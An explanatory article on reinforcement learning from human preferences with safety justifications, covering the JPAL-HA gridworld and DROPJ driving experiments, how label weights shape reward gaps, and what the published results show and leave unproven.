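When the model is undecided, the safety label produces a gradient twice as large as the default label's, which agrees with the proof. The two gradients are equal in size when the model's prediction is 0.875, halfway between the weights. Above that, the default label has the larger gradient, which makes the model less confident. In the conference version, Kazantzidis and colleagues claimed a larger gradient for safety pairs without any condition. The later version adds the words "around uncertain predictions", which makes the claim correct for pairs with one safe and one unsafe clip. Pairs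 with two unsafe clips also belong to the safety group, but their label is 0.5, so they produce no gradient when the model is undecided.

The inference from gradients to priorities is weaker, because a gradient describes one update, while the total pressure on the model also depends on how many pairs of each kind the data contain. If there were ten default pairs for every safety pair, the default pairs would start with a combined pull of 2.5 against 0.5. The driving data avoid this imbalance because the user deliberately drove onto the grass to create unsafe examples. Of the 600 pairs given to two labellers, 325 involved an unsafe clip, 103 did not, and both people skipped the rest. A dataset recorded from careful drivers could contain far fewer unsafe clips.

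The reward gaps support the conclusion more firmly because they describe where training would end rather than how it starts. If the model can fit both labels, the gap between a safe and an unsafe clip will be larger than the gap between two safe clips of different quality. But this result is also limited to pairs like those in the data. Neither argument gives a lower bound on the penalty for an unsafe step or an upper bound on how often the agent will enter an unsafe state. The theorem does not define "prioritise" in terms of either quantity, so it is better read as an explanation of why safer behaviour is likely than as a guarantee. The evidence that the car drove more safely comes from the experiments.

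### A priority that progress can still outweigh

Rewards add up over a plan, so enough progress can outweigh a violation. This can happen even when the model fits its labels perfectly, as in an invented example with a safety weight of 0.95 and a default weight of 0.75.

Suppose the reward depends only on tiles and grass. In the default pairs, the preferred clip covers one more tile, so each tile must add 1.10 to a clip's sum. The model also learns from clips A and B, and the safety label requires A's sum to be 2.94 higher than B's. B's two extra tiles add 2.20, so its four steps on the grass must subtract 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14, or about 1.29 each.

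The trained car then approaches a bend. Its planner imagines several sequences of actions in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards of each, and starts to carry out the one with the highest sum. Two of the candidates are:

| Plan | Tiles | Steps on grass | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay on the road | 3 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Cut the corner | 5 | 1 | 5.49 − 1.29 = 4.20 |

The planner cuts the corner. It would have stayed on the road if the short cut had gained only one tile. The model has learned correctly that A is better than B, but the label set the total penalty for four steps on the grass, and this plan needs only one. In general, the rule gives the same label to a brief contact and a long one, so long contacts in the training clips can lead the model to give brief ones only a small penalty.

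A safety weight of 1 increases the penalty for driving on the grass but does not remove the problem. If training stopped when the gap between A and B had reached 5, each step on the grass would lower the score by 1.80, and two tiles would still outweigh it. At a gap of 10, the penalty would be 3.05, and the car would need three tiles to outweigh it. The planner limits the problem by looking only fifteen steps ahead, because the car can gain only so many tiles in that time. A bound on the reward has the opposite effect. If every step's score must lie between −1 and 1, one unsafe step can score at most 2 less than the best possible step, and the rest of the plan may make up the difference. A separate safety constraint could reject the short cut however many tiles it gained.

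A planner that picks the highest sum makes the same choice if every reward doubles, so its choice depends on the penalty for a step on the grass measured in tiles, which is 1.2 in this example. Raising the safety weight to 0.98 increases the penalty to 1.4 tiles, while lowering the default weight to 0.6 instead increases it to 2.3. Changing the default weight can therefore have a larger effect, although lowering it also weakens the signal for making progress.

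The calculation also implies that two equal weights should give the same trade-off between score and safety, whatever their value. In the driving experiments, however, a car trained with both weights at 0.75 scored lower and touched grass more often than one trained with both at 1. This may be because softer labels produce smaller reward gaps, which a planner cannot easily distinguish from the reward model's errors. The exact trade-offs calculated are therefore only a guide to how the weights work.

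### Several dangers in one clip

Kazantzidis and colleagues extend the rule to a harder version of the game, with potholes that slow the car and other cars that it can hit. The designer gives each danger its own weight, in order of severity:

w_car ≥ w_pothole ≥ w_grass ≥ w_def

The most severe justification that applies to the pair sets the label, and the rule ignores all the others. If that justification has weight w_k, then

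μ = w_k if the person prefers the first clip, 0.5 if they are equal, 1 − w_k if the person prefers the second

The default justification always applies, so it sets the label when no danger applies. To save time, the person names only the most severe reason and then picks a clip.

In one of their examples, a car drives into a pothole and hits another car in the left clip, while the car in the right clip stays safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 0.98 for collisions, 0.95 for potholes, 0.9 for grass and 0.75 by default. The person answers "car" and "right". The collision is the most severe reason, so the label is μ = 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, and the right clip's reward should be 3.89 higher. Without the collision, the pothole would be the most severe reason, so the label would be 0.05 and the reward gap 2.94.

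Adding a collision to a clip with a pothole therefore increases the target gap by 0.95, but adding a pothole to a clip with a collision doesn't change it, so the model has to learn about potholes from clips in which nothing worse happens. If it has learned penalties of 2.94 and 3.89 from separate clips, it will predict a gap of 6.84 for a clip with both. Training on the label then lowers this prediction towards 3.89, but only weakly, because both gaps imply near-certainty and the slope of the loss is about 0.02. This conflict is much milder than the one that a label of 0.5 creates between a brief and a long contact with the grass.

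The formula can also rank some pairs that the single-danger rule would treat as equal. If one car touches the grass and the other hits a car, both clips are unsafe, but the person can name the collision and prefer the clip with the grass, which gives a label of 0.98. The label would be the same if the better clip were safe, so it does not record that touching the grass was also bad. If both clips contain a collision and only one contains a pothole, the person can name the collision and prefer the clip without the pothole. The label then uses the collision's weight, even though the pothole is what separates the clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas are possible, including ones that combine several active justifications.

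The order of severity affects the label only when the weights differ. If every safety weight is 1, a collision and a wheel on the grass produce the same label, so naming the danger adds no information beyond the clip being unsafe. A small reduction can have a large effect, because the gap grows without limit at a weight of 1 but has a target of 3.89 at a weight of 0.98. In the driving experiments, reductions of this size changed which dangers the car avoided. The designer currently chooses the weights by hand, but Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that common tasks will get standard values, and suggest that a later method could learn them.

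## Safety warnings given while the agent is acting

The graded labels for driving clips come from a method for a simpler grid-world setting, JPAL-HA (Justified Human Preferences for Active Learning with Hypothetical Actions), which Kazantzidis and colleagues published in 2022. Before the agent acts, a person compares two actions it could take next. The labels then train the policy directly, without a reward model.

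Much of JPAL-HA comes from an earlier method that does not use justifications. Frye and Feige, in *Parenting* (2019), modelled that method loosely on how people raise children. Parents stop a toddler before an accident but tend to comment on an older child's behaviour afterwards, and the method has a type of question for each case.

### When the agent asks

Before each step, the agent asks a question with probability p^f, where p is a number just below 1 that the designer chooses and f is the number of questions the agent has already asked from its current state. In a new state f is 0, so the agent always asks. The probability then falls with each question it asks there, at a rate that depends heavily on p.

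| p | Chance of asking after 1 earlier question | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Frye and Feige tested 0.99 and 0.5, and Kazantzidis and colleagues tested 0.95 and 0.8. The two groups also count f differently. In Parenting, the count depends only on the four neighbouring squares, so two places with water on the same side share a count.

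When the agent asks for a preference, it draws two different actions from its policy and carries out the one the person picks. In Parenting, the person can also answer "either", or reject both with "neither", which makes the agent draw again. The person can therefore stop a dangerous action without giving a reason.

When the agent doesn't ask, it takes the action its policy rates highest. In JPAL-HA, the agent may also record that action with a random alternative and ask about the pair at a later step. The agent never carries out the random alternative, so the person can judge a risky action that the agent hasn't taken. In Frye and Feige's version, the agent carries out exploratory actions to record them.

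Both types of answer go into one dataset, which trains the policy with the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first action is now:

q = π(a₁ | s) / (π(a₁ | s) + π(a₂ | s))

The probabilities of the two actions simply take the place of the exponentials of summed rewards.

Frye and Feige chose to train the policy directly, partly because comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward scale. In their example, a short route to the goal does irreversible damage and has a total reward of 0, while a route two steps longer does no damage and has a total of 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes the totals to −5 and −6, so the damaging route now scores higher. Training a policy on the choices avoids this error because it doesn't require setting such a constant.

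### One step beside water

In JPAL-HA, the person can add a warning that at least one of the two actions would kill the agent. Without a warning, the agent carries out the preferred action and stores the choice with one of the softer labels. A warning produces a stronger label and makes the agent ask about hypothetical actions, which are other moves it could have made from the same square.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of asking about behaviour that never happened. Its method uses optimisation to synthesise the hypothetical behaviour that would be most informative for a reward model. JPAL-HA doesn't need this optimisation because it only has to specify another direction.

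Suppose the agent reaches a square for the first time, with water to the right and below, and free ground above and to the left. The policy gives each direction a probability of 0.25. The agent has never asked from this square, so it must ask now, and it happens to draw the directions up and right. The exchange could go as follows.

| Question | Answer | What the agent can store |
|---|---|---|
| Up or right? | Up, with a warning | Up over right, label 1 |
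| Would left have been safe? | Yes | Left over right, label 1 |
| Would down have been safe? | No | Up over down and left over down, label 1 each |

The agent can also store right and down as equal, because both are fatal. Three answers then settle five of the six possible pairs, and only up versus left still needs a preference. The example is invented, but Kazantzidis and colleagues note that in most cases a yes-or-no answer about the new action is enough to add another entry to the training data. The agent then carries out the best safe action it has found.

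With a label of 1, minimizing the loss pushes the probability of moving right towards zero. If the person later prefers up to left, the label is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when up is three times as likely as left. Together, the labels lead towards probabilities of 0.75 for up, 0.25 for left and almost zero for the two steps into water. With plain preferences, "up over left" and "up over right" would both have a label of 1, so training would reduce the probabilities of left and right in the same way, even though left is only a detour and right is fatal.

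This also affects later questions, because the agent draws them from its policy. After the warning, it will rarely propose right or down again, so its next question from this square will probably be about up and left, the only pair still unresolved.

The warning doesn't help the agent on the step where the person gives it, since the choice of up has already kept the agent out of the water. It can only help later, when the agent acts without asking. Whether the person gives a warning also depends on which pair of moves is drawn for the first question. On a square with water on one side, three of the six possible pairs don't include the fatal move. If the first question is about one of those pairs, the person has nothing to warn about, and no hypothetical questions follow. On the next visit, with p at 0.95, there is a 5% chance that the agent acts without asking. It may then walk into the water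 if its network has learned elsewhere that moving right leads to the goal.

### Deaths and questions on the island

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of Island Navigation, one of the AI Safety Gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a small board with water, walls and a goal. If it steps into water, it dies and the episode ends. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it was. Training continues until the policy takes the fastest route to the goal.

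Each method was tested in 1,000 simulated trials in a conservative setting, with p at 0.95. On steps without a question, the agent had an 80% chance of recording a pair of actions and an 80% chance of asking about a recorded pair. JPAL is the version with justifications but no hypothetical actions.

| Mean per run | Parenting | JPAL | JPAL-HA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training deaths | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
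| Questions before acting | 26.25 | 31.12 | 25.92 |
| Questions about recorded actions | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| Total steps | 37.72 | 41.94 | 37.76 |

There were about 70 deaths in 1,000 runs with Parenting, 40 with justifications, and 20 with both justifications and hypothetical actions. Most runs with each method had no deaths.

Dunn's test, which compares groups by rank, gave a p-value below 0.00001 for the difference in deaths between Parenting and JPAL-HA. The evidence for each idea separately is weaker. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, the drop from 0.07 to 0.04 is about 2.7 standard errors and the drop from 0.04 to 0.02 is about 2.3. Rounding in the published figures could change either result by about one standard error.

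Justifications alone made training longer. The number of questions before acting rose by 19%, and the number of steps rose too. Kazantzidis and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the softer labels may have caused it. When the policy is equally likely to choose either of two safe actions, a label of 0.75 produces half the gradient of a label of 1, so the policy may need more answers to learn the fastest route.

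With JPAL, the agent seems to have acted without asking about as often as with Parenting, but with fewer deaths. It can record a pair only on a step where it doesn't ask, and it made 1.97 recordings per run with JPAL and 1.59 with Parenting. More frequent asking therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why JPAL was safer.

Hypothetical actions brought the numbers of questions and steps back to levels not significantly different from Parenting's. This fits the example beside the water, where follow-up answers settled pairs that the agent might otherwise have asked about on later visits. However, the results include no separate count of follow-up questions. If the 25.92 excludes them, people answered more questions with JPAL-HA than with Parenting, although the extra ones were mostly short.

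### How much comes from asking first

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, which had at least 20 deaths before it found the best route, compared with 0.07 per run for Parenting. Nearly all of the improvement over trial and error therefore comes from the parts that JPAL-HA shares with Parenting. The warnings and hypothetical actions together cut deaths further, from about 7 per 100 runs to 2. This is a large relative reduction, and it could matter a great deal if each death were a wrecked machine.

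The shared parts include learning from a person's choices and asking before acting. Frye and Feige's experiment separates the two. They trained agents on the island 1,000 times with each of four methods, and a program that knew the true reward and a safe policy answered all the questions.

| Method | Mean deaths | Questions before acting | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (policy gradients) | 2,300 | – | – |
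| Questions afterwards only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because the agents received about the same number of answers, 51 and 49. On average, the agent died 47 times when the answers came after it had acted and less than once when they came before. None of these answers included a reason, so the difference comes mainly from when the agent asked.

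The drop from 2,300 to 47 shows how much a policy can learn from choices even when they come too late to prevent a death, but it makes the method look better than it is. The program gave perfect answers and judged each action by its long-term consequences, which an agent learning by trial and error has to discover. The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Agents trained with policy gradients died over a hundred times as often as the minimum that Kazantzidis and colleagues give for Q-learning on their modified island. Their version of Parenting also had far fewer deaths than the original, 0.07 against 0.6, with about half as many questions. The figures are therefore comparable only within each study.

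The relaxed setting also suggests that safety depends heavily on asking questions before acting. With p at 0.8 and both recording probabilities at 0.5, JPAL-HA had 0.13 deaths per run and asked 24.02 questions before acting. Asking two fewer questions per run came with an extra 0.11 deaths, about twice the 0.05 reduction from warnings and hypothetical actions, so the agent with warnings was less safe than one without them that asked slightly more often. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the increase admissible and suggest choosing p according to how safe the application needs to be. They report the same trend among the three methods in this setting.

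### A robot with eight participants

Kazantzidis and colleagues then had eight people train a Thymio, a small wheeled robot, on a physical copy of the board. Participants answered through a keyboard. The robot ran JPAL-HA in the conservative setting, with a random seed chosen because it gave average results in simulation. Training took 5 minutes and 4 seconds on average. The same people did the experiment entirely on a computer, which took 3 minutes and 45 seconds.

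This shows that people can train a real robot this way in a few minutes on a very small problem. It is not evidence that warnings make a real robot safer, because nobody trained the robot with Parenting for comparison, and the published results report times but not the number of deaths. Kazantzidis and colleagues also had the impression that answering took participants minimal cognitive effort, but they did not measure it.

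### From the island to larger problems

The island suits this type of question unusually well because it has four actions, and a person looking at the board can see at once which of them end in water and which lead to the goal. Frye and Feige say that the two actions in a question should be high-level and understandable to people, not primitive motor patterns. A driver could hardly say which of two slightly different steering angles, each held for a fraction of a second, is unsafe. The two researchers suggest showing the person a video forecast of each action, but that needs a model that can predict what each action will lead to.

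The count f is also a problem in games with camera images. The agent may never see exactly the same image twice, so f would stay at 0 and the agent would ask at every step. Frye and Feige propose a neural network that estimates how new a state is. The agent's safety would then depend on that network, because the agent would be less likely to ask in a dangerous state that the network wrongly classified as familiar.

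Asking about single actions also limits the policy to the quality of the person's judgement about the next step. Frye and Feige address this with maturation, in which the person compares longer and longer clips and can see where a move leads. They tested it on a garden board where 13 plants can each be dry or watered, which gives 8,192 combinations. The simulated parent's own strategy watered about two plants in ten steps. After training on clips of one to four steps, the agent watered almost as many as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which watered more than five. But this took 4,000 questions, 1,000 at each clip length, compared with about 50 on the island.

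Some of this effort carries over to new problems. In another test, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a box into a position it could not be moved back from. Agents that had already trained on 20 or 40 such boards needed fewer questions to master ten new ones.

By 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues themselves wrote that methods with active human intervention, including Parenting and JPAL-HA, "struggle to scale in complex environments". They argue that constant oversight demands more than people can feasibly give, because the agent must pick the right moments to ask and pause its task each time. A car halfway through a bend can't wait for an answer the way the Thymio can on its square. In the driving work, they therefore asked the safety questions about recorded simulator clips, which people can judge at their own pace.

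## Safety justifications on simulated driving clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues call their driving method DROPJ, for Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications. The "dream world" is the learned simulator. "One-shot" means a person produces all the clips in a single session, instead of waiting for a program to generate new ones after each round of answers. The researchers tested DROPJ against five other ways of training a car, four of which also learn from a person's feedback in the simulator.

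### From recorded drives to a moving car

DROPJ starts from recordings of past drives, which contain pictures and actions but no rewards. For the standard game, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives of 1,000 steps each. They drove safely most of the time and sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose, to stand in for past accidents. Some failures, such as driving off a cliff, are too serious to record even once. In that case, the researchers would count being close to the edge as the unsafe state, because people could record that under controlled conditions.

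The world model learns from the recordings and follows a 2018 design by Ha and Schmidhuber. An encoder compresses each picture from 21,168 numbers (84 by 84 pixels in three colours) to 32, and a decoder turns those 32 back into a picture. A second network takes the 32 numbers, the driver's action and a memory of the drive so far, and predicts the next 32. It predicts a set of possibilities with probabilities because the same action can lead to different pictures, for example when the track beyond the edge of the view could bend either way. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input turns the network into a simulator.

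A person then drives the simulated car with the arrow keys while watching the decoded pictures. The experiment used ten drives of about 30 seconds each, or five minutes in total. The person explores freely and drives onto the grass on purpose, because the reward model needs clips of grass to learn from. The drives are used only to supply clips for the questions, and the agent does not imitate them.

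A program randomly cuts pairs of twenty-step clips from the drives. The person answers the safety and preference questions described earlier, and the graded labels, usually weighted 1 and 0.75, are used to train the reward model. The model's inputs are the 32 numbers, the memory and the action. The memory helps because a single picture does not show how fast the car is moving. A simulated labeller could not have answered the questions, since the game's own score does not apply to the simulator's pictures.

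The car can now drive without further training. It uses model predictive control, which means repeatedly planning a short way ahead and carrying out only the start of each plan. The planner considers fifteen action sequences, such as driving straight, turning left, braking, or one of these followed by another. The world model simulates each sequence for fifteen steps, and the reward model scores it. The car then carries out the first four actions of the best sequence before planning again. In the planning decision mentioned earlier, which Kazantzidis and colleagues illustrate, the plan with the lowest predicted return steered fully right for all fifteen steps, while the plan with the highest steered right for one step and then went straight.

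The car's safety therefore depends on both the reward model and the list of fifteen sequences. If every sequence on the list ends on the grass, the car will end up there too, however well the reward model has learned to penalise driving on grass.

### Training without touching the grass

The original game stands in for the real world in these experiments. DROPJ learns only from recordings and in the simulator, so its car never touches the original game's grass during training. The other four methods that use the simulator, with or without justifications, also had zero violations in training for the same reason.

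For comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a car by trial and error in the original game, with the game's score as its reward. They used DRQV2, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm designed for images. The car spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, equivalent to fifty complete drives, before it reached a mean return of around 2,800. This was the highest return in the experiments, and they treat it as an upper bound for the other methods. The trained car still drove on the grass at times because the reward for a new patch of track was ten times the penalty for a step on the grass.

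The drop from 50,000 steps to zero is a benefit of the simulator, so it is not evidence for or against justifications. The drop also doesn't account for the grass driving in the 600 recordings.

Justifications can only make a difference after training, when the car drives in the original game. Each car drove there ten times, on random tracks. The researchers measured the return and the grass rate, which is the share of the 1,000 steps that the car spent on the grass or the kerb.

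| Method | Source of the clips | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DRQV2 | None | The game's own score |
| ReQueST | Optimisation in the simulator | A label for each step |
| DROS | A person driving in the simulator | A label for each step |
| DROP | A person driving in the simulator | Preferences without ties |
| DROPe | A person driving in the simulator | Preferences with ties |
| DROPJ | A person driving in the simulator | Preferences with ties and safety justifications |

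### Clips from a driver or from an optimiser

ReQueST, a method by Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, synthesises hypothetical behaviour. Like DROPJ, it learns a world model from recordings and a reward model from feedback in the simulator, but it obtains its clips differently. An optimisation program searches for the behaviour that would be most informative for the current reward model, a person labels that behaviour, the reward model trains on the labels, and the search begins again.

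In the driving game, the search took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate one fifty-step clip. The ReQueST model with the best combination of return and safety needed 75 clips, so the person waited about four hours, on top of the time spent answering. DROPJ replaces this wait with five minutes of driving.

DROS isolates the effect of that change, because it uses a person's drives but keeps ReQueST's labels. Its return was higher than ReQueST's at every number of labels tested. Between the best models of each method, the difference in return was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), and the grass rate did not differ. Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the higher return to more varied clips. The person's clips averaged 25.64 on a score of how much the states within a clip differ from each other, and ReQueST's averaged 14.38. The optimiser found a few kinds of state that the person never visited.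 The researchers think these were probably too rare to matter, though rare states can matter a good deal for safety. They suggest adding a round or two of optimisation at the end if there is enough computing time.

### Preferences against labels for single steps

In ReQueST and DROS, the person labels one step at a time as "good" if the car reaches a new tile, "unsafe" if it is on the grass or kerb, and "neutral" if it stays on a tile it has already visited. The program gives these labels rewards of 10, −1 and 0. A single label takes much less time than a preference, so Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the methods at equal feedback time. After the first 20 minutes, all three preference methods had considerably higher returns than DROS. Although justifications lowered DROPJ's return somewhat, it still clearly beat DROS in a comparison of the best models (p = 0.0002).

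One reason may be that the step labels were hard to give. Tiles are barely visible in the simulator's pictures, so the person had to use clues such as the accelerator and the distance to the next bend to judge whether the car had reached a new tile. A person comparing two clips only needs to see which car went further.

Plain preferences had no clear effect on safety. DROP and DROPe did not stand out from the step-label methods in grass rate, and only DROPJ did, after about 40 minutes of feedback. Kazantzidis and colleagues say this is reasonable because neither plain preferences nor step labels have an explicit mechanism for safety requirements.

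For step labels, that explanation is incomplete. The label "unsafe" identifies the exact step at which the car was on the grass, which a preference between two clips can't do. The labels may have been weak on safety because the reward for an unsafe step was only −1, so one new tile outweighs nine steps on the grass. The researchers could have changed the reward to −10 or −50 without asking the person for new answers, but they report no such test. The comparison with DROPJ is therefore between a method tuned for safety and one that penalized driving on the grass only lightly. The two methods also differ in clip length (50 steps for labels, 20 for preferences), how far the planner looks ahead (25 steps and 15) and reward model design.

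### The effect of adding justifications

DROP, DROPe and DROPJ can be compared more closely because all three used 500 preference queries, which took about an hour to answer, and the same world model and planner settings. With plain preferences and ties, the car averaged a return of 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that with justifications, the return was 2,097 and the grass rate rounded to zero at three decimal places.

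The extended paper gives p-values for the three comparisons, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Comparison | Return | Grass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DROP and DROPe | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| DROP and DROPJ | 0.16 | 0.0036 |
| DROPe and DROPJ | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

Justifications reduced driving on grass compared with both versions of plain preferences, but they significantly lowered the return only compared with DROPe, the version that allows ties. DROPJ's return was 326 points (13%) lower than DROPe's. The difference in progress along the track was somewhat larger than the difference in return, because DROPe's car lost about 63 points per drive for its steps on the grass. By a rough calculation, DROPe's car covered 249 new patches of track per drive, compared with 210 for DROPJ's.

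DROPJ earned a lower return because its car slowed down for bends to stay on the road. The other cars often carried on without slowing down, which could take them briefly onto the grass or into a spin. Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that plain preferences may suit a real race better, while justifications would be preferable in a city centre.

The p-values compare particular trained cars over ten drives each. They don't measure how much the result would vary if somebody trained the reward model again or asked another person, and the main comparison uses one person's answers. The researchers also chose 500 as the best number of queries after looking at the return and grass rate. In a partial replication, a second person answered all the DROPJ questions, and the resulting car had a return of 2,086 and no contact with the grass. But nobody trained DROP or DROPe on a full set of the second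 person's answers, so the comparison has not been repeated.

Ten drives are also too few to establish that contact with grass is rare, even if the car never touched it on any of them. A car that touches the grass on a quarter of its drives would avoid it on all ten about 6% of the time.

The person's reasons gave the model no new information about which clips were better, because in the plain versions the person also preferred a car that stayed on the road to one that went onto the grass. The public code, which ilkaza released as *DROPJ*, switches between the three methods with two settings, one for justifications and one for ties. DROPe and DROPJ differ only in the softer labels that DROPJ gives to pairs of safe clips. The improvement in safety therefore came from knowing which comparisons involved danger and giving less weight to the rest. A reliable grass detector could have identified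 those comparisons without asking the person anything extra.

### Which weights worked

To see how the two justification weights affect the result, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained reward models with sixteen combinations of them, again using 500 queries. Each cell gives the mean return followed by the grass rate.

| Default weight | Safety weight 0.6 | Safety weight 0.75 | Safety weight 0.9 | Safety weight 1 |
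|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 446; 47.5% | 1,082; 21.4% | 1,272; 13.1% | 1,986; 0.2% |
| 0.75 | −235; 50.9% | 1,014; 19.2% | 1,332; 11.7% | 2,097; 0.0% |
| 0.9 | −365; 56.7% | −173; 53.6% | 1,095; 21.7% | 2,034; 1.1% |
| 1 | −658; 76.5% | −689; 78.8% | 547; 19.2% | 2,423; 6.3% |

The bottom right cell is equivalent to DROPe. With the safety weight kept at 1, lowering the default weight to 0.9 cut the grass rate from 6.3% to 1.1%, and lowering it to 0.75 cut the rate to zero. The returns for the three lower default weights are all close to 2,000. Differences of 50 or 100 points between them probably mean little, since the return of the second person's car had a standard deviation of 255 over its ten drives.

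Return and safety trade off only in this last column. Elsewhere in the table, cars that drove on the grass more also tended to score lower, because a car that spends half its drive off the road covers few tiles.

Setting the safety weight above the default weight was not enough to make the car safer than training on plain preferences did. Three combinations had a safety weight above the default but below 1, and their grass rates were 21.4%, 13.1% and 11.7%, compared with 6.3% for plain preferences. All three meet the condition of the theorem about safety justifications, but the theorem does not rule out a model that separates everything poorly.

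A default weight of 0.6 with a safety weight of 0.9 makes the target reward gap for safety more than five times that for an ordinary preference, compared with only twice for 0.75 and 0.9. The first combination should therefore have produced the more cautious car, but its grass rate was higher, at 13.1% against 11.7%. The likely cause is again that small reward gaps are easily lost among the model's errors, since a safety weight of 0.9 sets a target gap of only 2.2 between a safe clip and an unsafe one. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they trained only one model per cell. But the pattern along every row suggests that a designer who wants safety should keep its label at or very near 1 and soften the other labels, though not too far, since both measures were slightly worse at a default weight of 0.6 than at 0.75.

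### Weaker simulators and changed roads

DROPJ depends on the simulator for the clips and the car's plans. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore built deliberately poor world models from only 25 or 10 recorded drives instead of 600. For each model, they repeated the simulated driving and the feedback, once with plain preferences and ties and once with justifications.

With 25 drives, the simulator could barely reproduce bends. The return and safety of the car trained with justifications still fell only slightly, while those of the car trained with plain preferences fell more. The researchers explain that the reward model had still learned to keep the car on the road, which helped even in bends. With 10 drives, neither car could do more than very basic driving, because the planner could no longer predict where its actions would lead, and safety labels cannot make up for that.

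They also changed the game after training and watched how the cars coped.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Track driven in the opposite direction | The car still drove it successfully |
| Wider road | Little change |
| Narrower road | DROPe left the road unless the researchers retuned the planner; DROPJ tried to stay on even when the car barely fitted |
| Very sharp bends | DROPJ usually stayed on the road, sometimes by stopping |
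| Larger car | Performance fell slightly; DROPJ was better at staying on the road |
| New colour for the grass or the road | The car still drove competitively |
| New colours for both | The car drove much worse |

The researchers conclude that the safety gains from justifications persist under such changes. They describe these tests but publish no counts or p-values, so the evidence is weaker than for the standard game. A car that stops in a bend also keeps its grass rate at zero, but it makes no progress. Stopping might be right in a city when the car can't take the road ahead, but it could be dangerous on a motorway.

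From the colour tests, Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model associated grey with road and green with grass, so either colour was enough to guide the car, and it failed only when both were missing. In the standard game, the person only said whether a clip was safe, which does not identify the feature that made a clip unsafe. Green pixels predicted the person's answer well on every training track. A justification of this kind changes how strongly the model responds to a danger, but does not show whether the model is using the right feature to detect it.

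For small changes like these, the researchers suggest recording a few new drives and asking for a few more preferences. They also suggest varying colours, textures and lighting in the original recordings.

### Potholes and other cars

In the harder version of the game, potholes slow the car sharply, and the other cars drive slowly along the road under a fixed program. Besides the grass rate, the researchers measured the share of potholes and the share of cars that the agent hit, out of those it passed.

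This version needed much more data, training time and human feedback. With both hazards, the world model trained on 800 recorded drives for 42 hours, compared with about 10 hours for the standard game. The person made 60 simulated drives instead of 10 and answered 1,500 queries instead of 500. Part of the increase made up for clips that the person had to skip because the simulator produced false images. Scale is a general difficulty for world models. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention V-JEPA 2, a large world model from 2025 that trained on more than a million hours of video and then needed further training on robot data.

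They first added only potholes. A default weight of 0.75, with 1 for both hazards, gave lower grass and pothole rates than weights of 1 throughout. It also gave a higher return, partly because the car trained with weights of 1 throughout got stuck in potholes more often and lost time.

Lowering the weight on one hazard made the car avoid the other more consistently. With a weight of 0.95 for potholes and 1 for grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the weights were swapped, it nearly stopped hitting potholes and kept its distance from them, even if this meant driving on the grass.

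The results were mixed when other cars were also added. The table lists the weights for default reasons, grass, potholes and cars, in that order. Each result after the first row is relative to the car with all weights set to 1.

| Weights | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Return slightly below 2,000 |
| 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | Similar return; fewer collisions, but more grass and potholes |
| 1, 1, 0.98, 0.98 | Almost no grass; more potholes and collisions |
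| 1, 0.98, 1, 1 | Very few potholes and no collisions; more grass |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | Less grass; more collisions and slightly more potholes |
| 1, 1, 0.98, 1 | Slightly less grass; more potholes and slightly more collisions |

The first row again amounts to plain preferences with ties, so the first two rows repeat the comparison between DROPe and DROPJ in a harder setting. Neither car was safer overall. The most important limit on the result from the standard game is that the softer default label, which eliminated grass driving there, only exchanged one kind of accident for others here.

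Kazantzidis and colleagues explain this by noting that some default preferences were also about safety. The person often rejected a clip that ended with the car heading for an obstacle it had not yet hit. Because no hazard had occurred, the program stored the choice as an ordinary preference. A default weight of 0.75 then reduced the influence of this useful warning along with that of the preferences about distance and speed. The justifications record whether a hazard occurs within the clip, which works better for grass beside the road than for a moving car some distance ahead. Asking the person to count a dangerous approach as unsafe might help, but the researchers report no test of this.

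They therefore kept the default weight at 1 in the remaining tests and lowered the weights of individual hazards. This reverses the order they recommend, in which no hazard has a lower weight than a default reason. In the third row, for example, the label for avoiding a collision is slightly weaker than the label for covering more ground. Even a reduction of 0.02 changed which hazards the car avoided. Lowering the weights gave the designer some control over the balance between hazards, but at least one accident rate went up in each of these tests.

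One hazard can also lead to another, which the researchers call the carry-over effect. When they lowered the weight for collisions to 0.98, the car hit slightly more potholes, although the weight for potholes had not changed. They watched the drives and found that a collision often pushed the car towards a nearby pothole. At a weight of 0.75, the effect was more obvious, and other cars frequently dragged the agent's car off its route. Lowering the weight for potholes also led to a few more collisions, because a car that had slowed down in a pothole was easier for the cars behind it to hit.

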